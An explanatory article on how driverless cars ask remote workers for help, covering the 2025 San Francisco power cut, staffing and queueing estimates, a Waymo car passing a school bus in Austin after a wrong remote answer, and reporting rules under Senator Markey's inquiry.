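Another proposal would allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, such a road would have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier between opposing traffic, with no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. But pedestrians and cyclists could legally use it. The draft therefore adds a test with a cyclist travelling along the road. The cyclist would be much slower than the surrounding cars and harder for sensors to detect than a lorry.

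## Driverless cars: when the car asks a remote worker

A driverless car has no driver to confirm or veto a manoeuvre, so when its software can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to someone in an office. At Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, the question goes to a remote worker certified for that type of request. The worker answers it or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle. The car uses or rejects the advice, and the worker returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

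The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the workers respond only when a car asks and don't monitor particular cars.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its workers only give information or advice, much as dispatchers do for human drivers. At Motional, the car stops and sends a proposed plan, which the worker can approve or replace. This resembles the approval that some coding agents need before they run a command, except that Motional's car checks again that the manoeuvre is safe before making it.

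Waymo told Markey that its cars may ask a remote worker even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. Waymo's letter doesn't give the level of uncertainty at which a car asks.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. Tesla allows this as a last resort. A worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used this tool only in training.

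The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters most for latency, the delay in sending information between car and worker. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. A car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay could be dangerous if a remote driver were braking for a pedestrian, but with remote assistance the car does its own braking.

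*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) treats latency as a serious risk for remote assistance too, although it acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous level. An extra tenth of a second seems minor when the worker takes several seconds to answer. The wait for a free worker can be much longer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

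Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution dating from Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

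Waymo (2026) describes a case where remote help went wrong in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for help rose far above the usual level and workers took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions until a worker replied, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

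Waymo doesn't explain why the surge began at five. The sun had just set, so dead traffic lights may have become harder to recognise, or traffic may have grown more chaotic.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, totaling at least 53 hours. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the rest. That percentage would include a car that blocked a junction for twenty minutes before driving on. The 1,593 stops also include some caused by ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer from a remote worker.

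Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dead traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions.

The blackout mark can greatly change a car's confidence that a traffic light is dead. Suppose one light in 1,000 is normally dead, and the car's cameras are 10,000 times more likely to report a dead light when it is dead than when it is working. A report of a dead light is then right about 91% of the time, which may be too uncertain to act on without help. In a blackout where half the lights are dead, the same report is right 99.99% of the time. Waymo's cars can therefore ask remote workers fewer questions without accepting more risk at each junction. But if the mark remains after the power returns, the car will be 99.99% confident in a report that is right only 91% of the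 time.

### How many workers a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy about eight workers.

Eight or nine workers wouldn't be enough in practice, because questions arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model, where questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others to answer, cars would wait 34 seconds on average with nine workers. Twelve workers would cut that to about 1.4 seconds, but each would be idle about 30% of the time, which makes their jobs an obvious target for cost cuts.

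If a power cut raises the number of questions tenfold, to 10,000 an hour, the fleet needs about 83 workers. Fifty workers can answer only 6,000 an hour, so the backlog would grow by 4,000 an hour.

The queue soon stops growing if cars stand still while they wait, because a stopped car doesn't reach another junction and send another question. After about twenty minutes, roughly 600 cars would be moving and 400 would be stopped, each for about four minutes at a time. The moving cars would send 6,000 questions an hour, as many as the workers can answer. With only the twelve workers who were enough on a normal day, about 144 cars would be moving and 856 would be stopped, each for more than half an hour.

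Adding workers shortens the queue slowly because they need training and certification, whereas reducing the number of questions works at once. An operator can also take cars off the road before the queue gets long. Zoox monitors how busy its workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example with fifty workers, the queue would nearly reach its full length within twenty minutes, so an operator that took 55 minutes to suspend its service, as Waymo did, would act too late to prevent most of the stops.

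The order in which workers answer matters too. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Workers should start with the cars whose departure would free the most traffic, because answering the longest-waiting car first achieves little if another stopped car is in its way. Setting this order requires software that treats the cars as a fleet.

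An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads and phone networks along with the traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

### Staffing and request rates

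All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo was the most open about staffing. The table shows what Waymo, Zoox and Tesla said in February and March 2026.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on duty | About 70, for some 3,000 cars | Not given | Not given |
| Requests per mile or trip | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Location of workers | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | United States | Texas and California |
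| Remote driving | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | No | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Waymo has one worker on duty for about every 43 cars, but this ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer at most 8,400 questions an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate could be close to that or a hundred times lower, depending on how much time the workers spend idle.

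Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no figures. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but total requests could still have risen if other types became more common.

The companies call request rates trade secrets, and May Mobility adds that the rates aren't comparable because companies define them differently. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, since one may count every question and another only those a worker answers. A common definition would solve this, but each company's own trend would be useful even without one.

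### A wrong answer in Austin

A worker's answer can make the car behave worse. On 12 January 2026 a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

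The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was, but it asked for help and the answer led it to move illegally. All seven companies had told Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice. But a car can reject an answer only if it has other evidence that the answer is wrong. It can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about whether a bus's signals are active, since it asked because it was unsure.

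Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information. A missing US licence is unlikely to be the explanation, because the worker was in Michigan and Waymo's workers with foreign licences are in the Philippines. A delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain the worker's answer either. The preliminary findings don't describe what the worker could see, and the NTSB hasn't determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

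A sensible safeguard would be to require more evidence for "go" than for "wait". A single worker could keep the car stopped for a school bus, but two would have to agree before it moved. If each worker were wrong once in 1,000 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million times. In practice the same poor camera view could mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. The drawback is that the car would wait a few extra seconds behind a bus that turned out to be parked.

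By late January, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen citations for school bus violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the violations are from Austin and the encounters are nationwide.

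Waymo had updated its software in November 2025 to fix the problem. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. This shows that the update didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the count may cover more months and more driving after the update than before it.

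### When nobody answers

Companies generally design their vehicles to reach a safe position if help doesn't arrive. Aurora says that if no worker responds, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's car stops safely if it loses its connection during a request, and staff may go out to it if nobody can resolve the problem remotely.

Waymo's cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. During the power cut, however, the connection worked but the workers were busy, so the cars waited. A car needs a limit on how long it waits in both cases, because a driver stuck behind it is delayed just as much either way.

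What the car should do when that time limit runs out depends on the question. At a dead traffic light, it can treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross when its turn comes, as Waymo's cars already do without help. If its confidence is too low for that, it should turn onto another road or park. Behind a school bus, it should stay put until the bus moves or its signals are clearly off. If it is blocking a junction or a fire engine, it should move out of the way before planning its route.

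A coding agent can usually drop an unanswered request without harming anyone, but stopping a car can be dangerous. Markey's office also points out that pulling over works only if the car can do it without guidance. A company should therefore test whether its cars can pull over with the remote connection switched off, in the kinds of scenes that make them ask for help.

### Too many questions or too few

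An operator can tell whether its cars ask too often by recording what each car would have done without an answer. Suppose cars ask for confirmation at 10,000 dead traffic lights, and workers tell them to wait in ten cases. A later review finds that six of those ten answers prevented a mistake. At 30 seconds per answer, workers spent about 14 hours for each mistake prevented. That time is well spent if the mistakes would have been crashes, but not if they would have been short delays, so a low share of changed decisions isn't enough to justify fewer questions.

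The review also has to check the 9,990 cases in which the worker agreed with the car, because the worker and the car may both have been wrong. Waymo samples past requests for quality checks, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Neither company gave Markey an error rate. A better test would add recorded scenes with known answers to each worker's training sessions, including scenes where the car's proposed action is wrong. The results could also show whether accuracy falls during a shift, which seems worth knowing because Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

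Evidence that cars ask too rarely would come from incidents in which they didn't ask for help. For each illegal pass of a school bus, the operator should check whether the car asked and what answer it got. If it didn't ask, the approval threshold for school buses may be too low. If it asked and got a wrong answer, as in January, raising the threshold would only send more questions to workers who might also get them wrong. The operator should also review a random sample of encounters in which the car didn't ask and nobody complained.

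Waiting times show whether there are enough workers for the current threshold. The average can hide serious delays. If workers answer 99% of requests in five seconds and the other 1% in ten minutes, the average wait is only about 11 seconds. The longest waits by area and time of day, and the number of cars stopped in traffic while waiting for an answer, are more useful measures.

### What operators have to report

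California's utilities regulator requires robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events", stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for these figures but chose to disclose those from the power cut. It also objects that sometimes only an expert reviewing the stop can tell whether the car needed the help it received.

The two-minute limit can miss a lot of congestion. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars with ten times the usual questions, 75 workers would be almost enough. About a tenth of the cars would still be stopped at any moment, but only for about 40 seconds each, so few stops would last long enough to count.

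NHTSA's reporting rule for automated vehicles applies to crashes, so it doesn't cover a remote worker's wrong answer that leads a car past a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, the school district reported the violations, and its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. Most other road users don't have cameras, so similar mistakes at junctions or roadworks could easily go unreported.

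No federal standards cover remote assistance in general, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, but NHTSA does set conditions in some cases. Zoox says the exemption that covers its vehicles expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. In March 2026, Markey announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and was preparing a bill with rules on latency, workers' qualifications and location, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

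Such a bill should cover waiting times and wrong answers at least as thoroughly as latency. A useful report would give the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the share that workers answered, the longest waits, and the error rate found in random audits. With those figures, a regulator could distinguish a fleet that rarely needs help from one that needs it often and has so far had enough workers to provide it.
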